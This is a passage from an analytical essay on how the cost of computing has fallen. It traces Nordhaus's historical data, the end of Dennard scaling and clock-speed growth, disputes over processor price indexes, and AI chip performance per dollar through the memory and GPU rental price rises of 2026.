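From ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to the IBM mainframe of 1975, performance rose about 26,000-fold and an hour of use became two and a half times as expensive. The IBM PC was almost 200 times slower than the mainframe, but an hour on it cost about 1,200 times less, so a dollar bought roughly six times as many computations. The Dell was 13,800 times as fast as the IBM PC and its hourly cost was 2.6 times lower, so about 91 percent of the growth in computations per dollar came from performance.

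Much of the "cheaper" share after the 1970s therefore came from replacing one kind of machine with another, which saved money only for work that could run on a small computer.

More people also had computers as they became cheaper. Nordhaus estimates that in the mid-twentieth century the United States had about one unit of computing power per hour worked, where one unit equals one person calculating by hand. A median computer of the 1950s had 118,000 units, so this was equivalent to one such computer for every 118,000 people at work. By 2005 there were about a trillion units per hour worked, or slightly more than one typical machine of the time for each worker.

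### How firm is the 61 percent?

The medians are a weak point because Nordhaus takes the median of each column separately. The machine with the median performance may not be the one with the median cost, so the product of the two medians may not describe any actual computer. The 1990s figure of $3.01 an hour looks too high for this reason. In the 2002 draft, a Dell from 1997 with performance somewhat above the decade's median works out at 46 cents an hour. If the true figure for the 1990s was well below $3, more of the fall in machine-hour cost came in the step leading up to the 1990s figure and less in the step after it. The total fall from the 1970s to 2000–2006 would not change.

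The representative machines in Nordhaus's 2002 draft provide a second check on that total. Between 1970 and 2000, their performance rose about 1,100-fold and their hourly cost fell about 410-fold, so the share from performance was 54 percent. In the 1990s alone, that share was about 87 percent, in line with the comparison of the two PCs.

Two other problems push performance's share of the growth upward. The VAX-11/780 should by definition score 1 on the 2002 draft's scale, but the draft's data list it at 6.38. That score comes from the Moravec and Knight formulas, while scores for PCs come from later benchmarks, so the draft may overrate other machines of the 1970s as well. If a similar sixfold error remains in the 2007 data, performance has risen more since the 1970s than the table shows, and its share could be as high as 65 percent.

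The other problem is the assumption that computers were used for 2,000 hours a year. Big computers often ran day and night, and the US Army survey that supplied some of the staffing figures counted the employees needed to run a machine around the clock. A mainframe used for 6,000 hours a year would have a third of the capital cost per hour. The price of machine time would then have fallen by as little as 130-fold since the 1970s, and performance would account for up to 66 percent of the growth. With both corrections, the share reaches about 70 percent. The estimates range widely, from 54 to 70 percent, but performance accounts for more than half of the growth in all of them.

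### Clock cycles and work per cycle

Performance rose because computers ran more clock cycles per second and did more work in each cycle. The median clock speed in Nordhaus's data rose from 25,000 cycles per second in the 1940s to 1.8 billion in 2000–2006, a factor of 72,000. Performance rose about 500 million-fold over the same period, so the work done per cycle must have grown about 7,000-fold.

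Clock speed and work per cycle contributed about equally to the growth in computing speed from the 1940s to the 1970s, rising 222-fold and 201-fold respectively. From the 1970s to 2000–2006, clock speed contributed more, rising 324-fold while work per cycle rose only 35-fold. In the table above, work per cycle similarly grew about 210-fold from ENIAC to the IBM mainframe and 39-fold from the IBM PC to the Dell. For the later period, faster clocks account for 38 percent of the growth in computing per dollar, more work per cycle for 23 percent and cheaper machine time for 39 percent.

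The starting point of 25,000 cycles a second is fragile. Nordhaus's 2002 draft lists clock speeds for eight machines of the 1940s. Four ran at 60 cycles a second or fewer and four at 50,000 or more, so none ran near 25,000. The midpoint between the middle two is 25,030, which matches the median in the 2007 study. Measured from ENIAC's 100,000 cycles a second instead, clock speed rose 18,000-fold by 2000–2006.

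"Work per cycle" is also a loose term, because the formulas for early computers count memory as well as arithmetic. In the 2002 draft's version of Knight's formula, the score rises with the square root of memory. The median machine's memory grew about 1,100-fold between the 1940s and the 1970s, which by itself would raise the score 33-fold. For many machines, Nordhaus averages this score with one from Moravec's formula, which gives memory much less weight. The effect on his index is therefore smaller, but some of the apparent gain in work per cycle is still a gain in memory capacity.

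With that reservation, performance in this data is close to serial speed. Nordhaus notes that until about 2000 most personal computers performed operations one after another. By contrast, IBM's Blue Gene/L, the largest supercomputer of 2006, used 131,072 processors. He estimates that it was about 53,000 times as powerful as the best PC in his data, so each processor contributed less than half as much computing power as that PC.

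## What changed when clock speeds stopped rising?

Around 2004, processor clock speeds stopped rising after decades of rapid growth. Computing per dollar kept growing, but manufacturers now got much of the growth by putting several processors on one chip. The extra processors increase throughput, but a task that can't be split among them gains little.

### Why smaller transistors ran faster

A processor's clock can run no faster than its transistors can switch on and off. Every two or three years, chipmakers reduced the width of the smallest feature they could make by about 30 percent. Each transistor then took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5), so about twice as many fitted on a chip of the same size. Smaller transistors also switch faster. According to *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021), cutting a transistor's length by 30 percent also cut its switching delay by 30 percent, which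 allowed the clock to run about 40 percent faster.

Twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, would have used 2.8 times as much power if the energy per switch had stayed the same. That energy is proportional to the transistor's capacitance (how much charge it takes per volt) multiplied by the square of the voltage. Shrinking the transistor reduced its capacitance by about 30 percent, and engineers lowered the voltage by about 30 percent too. Multiplying the three factors of 0.707 gives about 0.35, so each switch used about 35 percent as much energy as before, and the new chip ran 40 percent faster on the same power. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM.

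Designers also used the extra transistors to do more in each clock cycle. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* puts that gain at about 1.4 times per generation, which together with the faster clock doubled performance. The cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, so by Flamm's estimate each transistor became 20 to 30 percent cheaper to make every year. In that period, chips became both faster and cheaper largely because their transistors shrank.

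### Leakage and heat

Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage, which became harder. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. To keep a transistor fast at a lower supply voltage, designers have to lower the threshold too. A transistor with a very low threshold never turns fully off, so it leaks current and gives off heat even when idle. Thinner insulation under the gate adds to the leakage, because electrons can tunnel through it.

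The chip industry saw the problem coming. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) presented the industry's shared technology roadmap, under which the supply voltage of fast processors would fall from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.7 in 2007. Over those six years, the leakage of a switched-off transistor would rise about a hundredfold. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, warned that designers were running out of ways to gain speed through power, citing a voltage cut of 15 percent per generation instead of 30.

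With the smaller cut, the energy per switch only halves. Doubling the number of transistors uses up that saving, leaving none for a faster clock. Gustavus Adolphus College also reports this halving for the later generations.

| Change per generation | Under Dennard scaling | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 2 times as many | 2 times as many |
| Supply voltage | 30% lower | 15% lower |
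| Energy per switch | 2.8 times less | 2 times less |
| Clock speed at the same power | 1.4 times higher | unchanged |

Manufacturers could still raise clock speeds by using more power, until the chips produced too much heat. Flamm writes that in 2004 Intel's Pentium 4 design reached both its highest clock speed and the limit of what cheap air cooling could handle.

Another source of faster clocks was running out. Kahng attributed half of the past improvement to dividing the work into shorter steps, so that each clock cycle contained less work. But every extra division adds overhead, and designers were close to the point where shorter steps would gain nothing.

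### Several cores

A slower clock needs less voltage, so two slow processors are more efficient than one fast one. Suppose an engineer lowers a processor's clock speed and voltage by 20 percent each. Ignoring leakage, power is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, so it falls to 0.8 × 0.8², or about half. Two such processors use roughly the same power as the original and together do 1.6 times as much work per second. A single task on one of them takes 25 percent longer.

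Building a bigger, more complex processor was a poor alternative to raising clock speeds. Kahng cites a rule of thumb that a new design takes up two to three times the area of its predecessor and performs only 50 percent better. Two copies of the old design fit in the same space and can double the throughput.

AMD, Intel's main rival, released a desktop chip with two processors, or cores, in 2005. Intel's Core 2 Duo followed in mid-2006. It ran at a much lower clock speed than the Pentium 4 but did more work per cycle.

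Software used to run faster on each new chip without any changes. Once clock speeds stopped rising, programmers had to divide their programs among the cores, and any part that had to run in sequence limited the gain. Nintil's *Progress in semiconductors, or Moore's law is not dead yet* gives the example of Chrome's JavaScript engine, which runs on a single thread (one sequence of instructions), so adding cores doesn't speed it up.

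Heat also limits how many cores can run at once. Flamm cites a 2013 projection that by 2018 up to half of a chip would have to stay switched off at any moment.

### Kurzweil's clock-speed forecast

Kurzweil's 2005 book includes a graph of clock speeds up to 2016, *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic Plot*. According to its source note, the data from 2001 onward come from the 2002 update of the industry roadmap. The previous edition, which Kahng presented, forecast 4.0 GHz in 2004, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The 2004 forecast was close, but according to Flamm, Intel then shipped nothing faster than 4 GHz for well over a decade. Qualcomm's fastest laptop processor of late 2025 peaks at 5 GHz.

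The roadmap's figures were partly targets. Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the tensions in writing it, and some requirements had no known solution. The forecast allowed for a slowdown, with clock speeds doubling every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. Kurzweil plotted these figures as a continuation of the historical data.

The error had no visible effect on his more famous chart. In MIRI's article, Muehlhauser and Rieber note that his 2012 book still shows calculations per second per $1,000 growing exponentially, with several data points after 2004, though they could not find the data behind it. On such a chart, four cores at 3 GHz count the same as one core at 12 GHz if they do the same work per cycle and cost the same.

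### The cost of one task and of many

The best evidence on how far speed and throughput diverged comes from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit that publishes test programs for processors. Its "speed" scores measure how long a computer takes to finish one task, and its "rate" scores measure how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Both have separate versions for whole numbers (integers) and numbers with a fractional part (floating point).

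Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used these scores to extend Nordhaus's work to 2022. They linked three generations of the tests through computers scored on more than one generation, and removed outliers such as systems with hundreds of chips. They then matched the scores to inflation-adjusted processor prices and fitted a trend whose slope could change in 2005 and 2015.

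Their table prints base-10 logarithmic rates as if they were percentages, so the results need converting. If the base-10 logarithm of cost falls by r a year, cost falls by 1 − 10⁻ʳ. The 25.4 "percent" for integer rate in 2000–2005 is an r of 0.254, or a fall of 44 percent a year. The last column below follows from the yearly rates.

| Test | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 | Total fall in cost |
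|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer rate | −44% a year | −22% | −11% | about 530 times |
| Floating-point rate | −45% a year | −21% | −9% | about 430 times |
| Integer speed | −22% a year | −13% | −5% | about 22 times |
| Floating-point speed | −30% a year | −17% | +15% | about 15 times |

Over the whole period, cost fell by almost three orders of magnitude on the rate tests and by just over one on the speed tests. On both rate tests, the yearly fall halved after 2005 and halved again after 2015, although according to the abstract the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. On the integer speed test, neither the slowdowns in the decline nor the 5 percent fall after 2015 is statistically significant.

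More than half of the gap between integer rate and integer speed scores appeared before 2005, when desktop processors still had one core. The two scores should rise together for single-core systems, so part of the gap may come from which computers manufacturers submitted to each test. The sample also consists mainly of high-end servers, so it is less informative about home computers.

The cost of floating-point speed rose after 2015, the clearest case of throughput and speed diverging. Coyle and Hampton suggest that AI and similar uses raised demand for chips good at this arithmetic, and that shortages after 2020 raised prices further. Another likely reason is that a buyer pays for every core on a chip, including those a single task leaves idle, so adding cores can raise the price of a server chip much more than the speed of one program.

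### Did processor prices stop falling?

Coyle and Hampton compared prices with performance directly. Economists who construct price indexes instead estimate how much the price of a processor of unchanged quality falls each year. In the official US index, processor prices fell by 48 percent a year in 2000–2004, 26 percent a year in 2004–2009 and 6 percent a year in 2009–2013. Economists disagree about whether that slowdown was real.

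Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the apparent slowdown in the decline of chip prices was mostly a measurement error. The official method tracks the price of the same model over time. That worked while Intel cut the prices of its older chips. Intel did so within a year for every desktop model introduced in 2000 and 2001, but for only about 20 percent of those introduced in 2010–2012. Suppose a chip costs $300 both this year and next, and next year Intel also sells a chip twice as fast for $300. The official method shows no price change, although $300 now buys twice the performance.

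Byrne and colleagues therefore compared different models, using an equation for each pair of neighbouring years:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(SPEC score) + d × (1 in the second year, 0 in the first)

Here d gives the change in price for a chip with the same score. The estimate uses only prices from each model's first four quarters, because Intel might have secretly discounted older chips for large customers. Without such discounts, the older chips had become poor value and probably sold in small numbers. By this method, prices fell 42 percent a year in 2000–2004, 46 percent in 2004–2009 and 42 percent in 2009–2013.

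Flamm used the same Intel price lists and found that price declines slowed sharply. His equation controls for a dozen features of each chip, including clock speed, number of cores, memory and power consumption. Prices fell about 50 percent a year from late 2001 to early 2004, 10 percent a year until the start of 2006, 35 percent a year until 2009, and only 3.5 percent a year from late 2010 to 2014.

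The choice of quality measure explains most of the disagreement. When Byrne and colleagues replaced the SPEC score with a list of chip features, their index also slowed, to 18 percent a year in 2004–2009 and 14 percent in 2009–2013. They think this result is wrong because clock speed dominates the features. Clock speed had stopped rising, so the equation based on these features showed almost no improvement even though chips were running programs faster.

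Flamm replies that features affect what a chip costs to make as well as how it performs, so leaving them out distorts the result. In a simulated market where the true price fall was $10, an equation that included only performance estimated a fall of $75. He also cites a 2017 study by Sawyer and So, who added chip features to the SPEC equation and found much slower price declines. He objects to using only the first four quarters because Intel sells most units of a model after that.

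The question of secret discounts remains open because Intel does not publish what large computer makers pay. Flamm compared list prices with the retail prices of 163 Intel processors between 2000 and 2010 and found that the relationship between the two did not change after 2006. Byrne and colleagues had already replied to an earlier version of this argument that small buyers could have paid the list price while large computer makers got discounts.

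Neither index measures calculations per dollar. In Byrne and colleagues' equations for 2006 onward, a chip that scored 10 percent higher sold for 22 to 31 percent more. Their index therefore treats a 10 percent gain in performance as a much larger gain in value, so it falls faster than the price of a calculation.

Their data also allow a simpler estimate. The average launch price of the tested chips fell 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, and SPEC rate scores rose 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Together, these imply that the cost of throughput fell about 31 percent a year. Even that may overstate the decline, because the tested chips may have included more cheap models over time. The average launch price fell 59 percent over the period for chips with SPEC scores but only 14 percent for chips without them.

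Coyle and Hampton's more direct estimate of 22 percent a year for 2005–2015 supports Flamm's claim of a slowdown, but not of a near halt. Manufacturing costs show a similar pattern. In figures that Intel showed investors in 2012, the cost of making a transistor fell by about 30 percent a year in the mid-2000s and 18 percent a year from late 2007 to 2012. Intel's 2015 version shows no such slowdown, which Flamm thinks is probably because Intel changed how it measured transistor density. Flamm also notes that Intel set out to raise its profit margins from about 2010, when competition from AMD had weakened, so slower technical progress may not fully explain the slower price cuts.

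### Single-thread performance up to 2026

Single-thread performance kept improving after clock speeds stalled, because cores did more work in each cycle, but it improved more slowly. Flamm found that Intel's desktop processors improved by 58 percent a year on SPEC's integer speed test in 1995–2000, 33 percent in 2000–2004 and 17 percent in 2005–2016. The drop from 58 to 33 percent came before clock speeds stalled.

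Even the 17 percent may overstate the gain for a single thread, because a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, can sometimes divide a test program among several cores automatically. *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* (Rupp) attributes most of the recent gains to this and to instructions that process several numbers at once. But *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) found that including the tests affected by automatic division raised most scores by no more than 25 percent. Growth of 17 percent a year triples performance in seven years, so automatic division can explain only a small part of that growth.

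How much AMD's server chips improved per dollar depends on which models are compared. The blog Database Architects lists their cores, clock speeds, work per cycle and prices from 2017 to 2022. A 32-core model cost $2,100 in June 2017, and one from November 2022 cost $2,730. The newer model ran at 3.3 GHz instead of 2.0 and each core did 57 percent more per cycle, so each core was 2.6 times as fast and throughput per dollar doubled. These speeds apply when all the cores are busy. A single task gained less, because a core working alone can run faster than the listed speed. Over the same period, AMD's largest model grew from 32 to 96 cores and its price rose from $2,100 to $10,625. Its throughput rose 5.7-fold, but its throughput per dollar rose only 12 percent.

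The evidence for recent desktop computers is thinner. A reader commenting on The Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) estimated that a high-end PC of 2025 was about twice as fast as one from 2018, whereas performance had doubled every two years from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. That would mean growth slowed from 41 percent a year to about 10 percent.

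Tom's Hardware's *PassMark sees the first yearly drop in average CPU performance* (2025) reported that the average processor score of laptops tested by PassMark's users had fallen 3.4 percent. This is weak evidence of a decline because the scores measure overall rather than single-thread performance, and the 2025 figures covered only 41 days, according to Club386's *Average CPU performance falls for first time in over 20 years* (2025).

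In May 2026, SPEC released a new set of tests that still measures speed and throughput separately. The scores can't yet extend the older trend because, as ServeTheHome explains, there is no official conversion from the 2017 tests. But they show how little a single task can gain from more cores. In SPEC's integer speed results, an ASUS server with one 192-core AMD chip scores 7.47, and a similar server with two of the same chips scores 8.46, only 13 percent higher. In the floating-point speed results, the gain is 32 percent. The second chip doubles both the number of cores and the amount spent on processors, so the two servers would look equal on a chart of peak calculations per second per dollar of processor.

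## Are AI chips getting cheaper or more powerful?

AI chips have become far more powerful and more expensive. Performance has risen faster than price, so a dollar spent on chips buys more computing than it did a few years ago. Falling chip prices have contributed almost nothing to that gain. In 2026, scarcity pushed up the prices of memory and rented chip time, but the best data on performance per dollar end in 2025 and don't include these increases.

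### What buyers got for their money, 2023 to 2025

Epoch AI's analysis covers 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese makers Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, it adds up the performance of all the chips sold and divides by what buyers spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance of a chip × units sold) / Σ (price of a chip × units sold)

Each chip is weighted in proportion to how much buyers spend on it. An exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters of 2023 to 2025 shows performance per dollar rising by 49 percent a year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years.

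Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced its Hopper generation. In the second quarter of 2024, Hopper's H100 and H200 chips accounted for 70 percent of spending and Blackwell for none. Blackwell's share had reached 79 percent by the end of 2025.

The estimated growth rate depends on the method used, because the data contain only one jump. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40 percent a year. Any such estimate reflects a single change of chip generation, and growth would slow again if the next generation came late or brought a smaller improvement.

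The longer history looks similar. In Epoch AI's older data on graphics chips, throughput per dollar doubled roughly every 2.5 years, while throughput doubled every 2.3 years. This implies that prices rose by about 2 percent a year, so the growth in throughput per dollar came from better performance rather than lower prices.

### From the P100 to the GB300

Nvidia released the P100 in 2016 and the GB300, a Blackwell chip, nine years later. Epoch AI puts the GB300's price at about 5.5 times the P100's launch price, in 2025 dollars. The GB300 is roughly 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

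Performance doubled about 7.6 times between the two chips and price doubled about 2.5 times, so performance per dollar doubled about 5.2 times. Measured in doublings, the increase in performance equaled about 147 percent of the gain in performance per dollar, and the higher price offset 47 percent.

The same pattern holds across Nvidia's whole data-centre range. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by 41 percent a year, and performance again accounted for about 140 percent of that growth.

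"Performance" here means throughput, and only a small part of its growth came from a faster clock. The table uses rounded figures from Nvidia's specifications for the plug-in version of the P100 and for one GPU of the GB300. The GB300 figures for area and clock speed are approximate.

| | P100 (2016) | GB300 (2025) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | 1.3 GHz | 2 GHz | 1.5 |
| General-purpose arithmetic units | 3,584 | 20,000 | 5.6 |
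| Silicon area | 610 mm² | 1,600 mm² | 2.6 |
| Transistors | 15 billion | 208 billion | 14 |
| Units for multiplying matrices | none | 640 | |
| Smallest number format | 16 bits | 4 bits | |

More units and a faster clock together make the GB300 about 8.6 times as fast at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Most of the remaining gain comes from its matrix units, which Nvidia introduced in 2017 and calls Tensor Cores. A general-purpose unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the first Tensor Cores multiplied two 4 × 4 blocks of numbers and added a third, and later ones handle larger blocks. The 4 × 4 operation takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Neural network computation consists largely of such block multiplications, so Tensor Cores suit AI much better than most other software.

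The faster clock accounts for about 8 percent of the doublings in performance between the two chips, the additional general-purpose units for a third, and the matrix units for half. The remaining tenth comes from an extra boost at 4-bit precision. The extra units don't speed up a chain of steps that each depend on the one before, and the GB300's clock is only about one and a half times as fast.

For Blackwell, Nvidia increased the silicon area by joining two pieces of silicon, or dies, and selling them as one GPU. It did this because its chips had already reached the maximum size that chipmaking equipment can print. Del Sozzo and colleagues also count the pair as one chip. If each die were counted separately, the 200-fold gain over the P100 and the rise in price would both be half as large.

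### How many bits?

Precision is the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. With fewer bits, each number is less exact, but the chip can move and multiply more numbers at once. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that halving the number of bits generally doubles the operations per second.

A company can therefore report rapid progress just by switching to numbers with fewer bits. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that the company's chips improved a thousandfold in eight years, from 19 trillion operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. But the P100 figure is for 16-bit numbers, while the B200 figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that half of them are zeros, which the chip can skip. Dropping that assumption halves the gain, and comparing both chips at 16 bits divides it by about four, which leaves a factor of roughly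 130.

Epoch AI corrects for the change of format by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a 4-bit operation counts a quarter as much as a 16-bit one. The 49 percent trend and the comparison of the P100 with the GB300 both use this measure of performance, bit-operations per second.

The table shows the results of other ways of counting. Its GB300 column mostly uses figures for the B300, a slightly slower version of the same GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite the P100's 16-bit figure and the B300's 8-bit and 4-bit figures. The B300's 16-bit and matrix 32-bit figures follow from the halving rule, and the rest are Nvidia's specifications. The P100 had no faster format for numbers with fewer bits, so its 16-bit speed is also the baseline for 8-bit and 4-bit work. The last column assumes the 5.5-fold rise in price.

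| What counts as an operation | P100, trillion per second | GB300/B300, trillion per second | Gain | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 4.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 times | 0.05 times |
| 32-bit, general-purpose units | 9.3 | 80 | 8.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 32-bit, matrix units | 9.3 | 1,125 | 121 times | 22 times |
| 16-bit | 19 | 2,250 | 118 times | 22 times |
| 8-bit, uncorrected | 19 | 4,500 | 237 times | 43 times |
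| 4-bit, uncorrected | 19 | 14,000 | 737 times | 134 times |
| 8-bit, corrected for bits | 304 | 36,000 | 118 times | 22 times |
| 4-bit, corrected for bits | 304 | 56,000 | 184 times | 33 times |

Depending on the format, a dollar in 2025 bought from a twentieth to 134 times as much computing power as in 2016. Epoch's factor of 37 is close to the corrected 4-bit figure, and the GB300's slightly higher speed probably explains the difference. The correction leaves some of the benefit of small numbers, because the B300 is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, rather than twice. A user whose model needs 8 or 16 bits gets about 22 times as much computing power per dollar. Over nine years that is a gain of 41 percent a year, the same rate Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit work across the whole range. It is the fairest single figure for AI because both chips do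 the same kind of arithmetic.

The two rows for 32-bit numbers differ because of the matrix units. These use a shortened format called TF32, which keeps the range of a 32-bit number but fewer of its digits. Del Sozzo and colleagues count it as 32-bit. Epoch AI's hardware database lists general-purpose and matrix speeds separately, and Our World in Data takes its graph of 32-bit performance per dollar from that database. If the graph uses the general-purpose figures, it will show very little of the progress that matters for AI. (The site does warn that AI training usually runs at lower precision.)

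The same choice helps explain why studies disagree. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that 16-bit performance grew 62 percent a year, while Epoch estimated 36 percent in earlier studies of 170 devices from many makers. Epoch tracked matrix units separately, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues switched to matrix-unit performance as soon as those units appeared. They argue that matrix and non-matrix units compete for space on the chip, so a buyer who gets more of one gets less of the other.

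Nvidia's best chips have become slower at the 64-bit arithmetic that some scientists still need. Their 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and Nvidia has since given the space to smaller number formats. The Next Platform's *Driving HPC Performance Up Is Easier Than Keeping The Spending Constant* attributes a large rise in GPU prices to the AI boom. It predicts that $200 million will buy much less ordinary 64-bit computing on coming supercomputers than it did on El Capitan, a recent American machine built with AMD chips.

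### Peak speed and useful work

All these figures are theoretical peaks. Nvidia calculates them at the boost clock, which a chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Reaching them also requires data to arrive fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from memory grew by 23 percent a year, but the rate per dollar grew by only 8 percent. For a program limited by memory, performance per dollar would have taken about nine years to double, instead of two.

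The useful work that chips do can also grow faster than their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while the chips' peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of that peak capacity could therefore support almost 80 percent more agent work than a year earlier, a gain that a graph of operations per dollar would not show.

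### Price and cost

AI chips sell for much more than their components cost. Epoch AI estimates that the components of the AI chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon cost $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Buyers spent about $120 billion and $196 billion in those years, according to the sales data behind the 49 percent trend. Components made up less than a fifth of spending in 2024 and about a quarter in 2025. The rest covered assembly, testing, research and substantial profit.

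Together, the two datasets suggest that much of the recent gain came from smaller markups. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, but performance per dollar of components rose by only about 32 percent. On those figures, more than half of the improvement came from prices rising less than component costs. The estimate is rough because the sales data include Chinese chips missing from the component data, and the component data count chips when factories make them rather than when buyers receive them.

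Prices also depend on what buyers are allowed to buy. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American limits on exports to China. It offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar, yet buyers spent around $18 billion on it from early 2024 to late 2025. They had few legal alternatives, and the H20 had fast memory, which Epoch's performance measure doesn't include.

Google's and Amazon's chips look cheap in Epoch AI's data partly because Epoch counts them at procurement cost, which excludes the profit a chip designer would make by selling them. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Amazon's Trainium2 gave 1.9 times as much. If Google had sold its chip at 2.5 times what it paid, its advantage would have disappeared. A markup of that size is plausible, given Nvidia's high profits.

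However, the lower figure is closer to Google's own cost. A company that makes its own chips has to pay its designers, but it avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. Outside customers usually rent Google's chips through its cloud service, at prices that include Google's margin. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun selling the chips directly, so a market price should eventually replace the estimate.

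The H100 is the only chip whose price changes in the data, falling from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The analysis would therefore miss any discounts on other chips. The H100's price cut contributed little to the overall trend because buyers were already switching to other chips. Spending on the H100 and H200 fell from $8.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.6 billion in the fourth.

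Even the starting prices are uncertain. Nvidia does not usually announce official prices for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues dropped about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar analysis because they could not find reliable prices.

### Memory became scarce in 2026

In 2026, the price of memory rose faster than chips improved. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* (2026) reports that a standard 16-gigabit memory chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, was 369 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but manufacturers shipped only about 4 percent more DRAM, so the average price per bit was about four and a half times as high.

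A rise like that, with almost no change in volume, points to scarcity. So does the profit at Micron, one of the three big memory makers, which kept about 87 cents of each dollar of revenue after production costs in its latest quarter.

AI chips need a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM placed beside the processor. Epoch AI found that memory's share of the chips' component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, before most of the increase in memory prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* lists 288 gigabytes of HBM for the B300, more than twice as much as for the H200. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027 for HBM4, the newest type. At $4 per gigabit, 288 gigabytes would cost about $9,200, not including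 the processor.

The forecast comes from the market researcher TrendForce. TrendForce also expects memory and flash storage to grow from 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026).

Memory shortages can also change the chip itself. According to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), a Chinese news report, Nvidia was considering memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its coming Rubin Ultra chip. Each GPU would have a third less memory, so the same memory supply could equip 50 percent more GPUs. The chip's peak operations per second would not change, so a price-performance graph based on that figure would not show the reduction in memory.

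### Renting the same chip for more

Rental prices show the effect of scarcity most directly, because the chip stays the same. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Most people in the market had expected the price to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. By March, short-term capacity had sold out for every type of GPU, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before late summer.

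SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and for image and video generation, and to expensive servers. Server makers raised their prices by more than their component costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or cancelled new data centres, which reduced the supply of chips to rent.

Rents kept rising. By October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, they had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the Blackwell B200 and 160 percent for the H200. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. A dollar spent renting a B200 bought less than half as much computing as in January.

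The H100 and H200 have the same peak speed, but the H200 has more and faster memory. In mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The H200 was at $6.53 an hour some weeks later. Customers were apparently paying more than twice as much for the same peak speed to get better memory.

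By this measure, newer chips had also lost their advantage for renters. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. That is about four times the October price of an H100, for roughly three and a half times the peak performance by Epoch's measure. At Epoch's 2025 purchase prices, the B300 would have given a buyer more than twice as much performance per dollar as the H100. The rental prices come from different weeks and methods, so the comparison is approximate, but the difference between buying and renting is large.

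Rent is also a poor guide to machine-hour cost. When rents rose in 2026, an operator that had bought its H100s in 2023 earned more from them, but what it had paid for them did not change.

Advertised prices can differ a lot from what customers pay. In the same October week, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53, almost 30 percent above the transaction price. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) found that the median advertised price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the price for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Part of that change comes from differences in which chips were on offer each month.

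There is much less evidence on purchase prices. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026) found single H100 cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. Epoch's 2025 estimate of $26,000 is near the bottom of that range, but it is for typical transactions, not resellers' listings. The listings give no sign that the earlier price cuts continued, and they cannot show how much scarcity raised the price of the chip itself.

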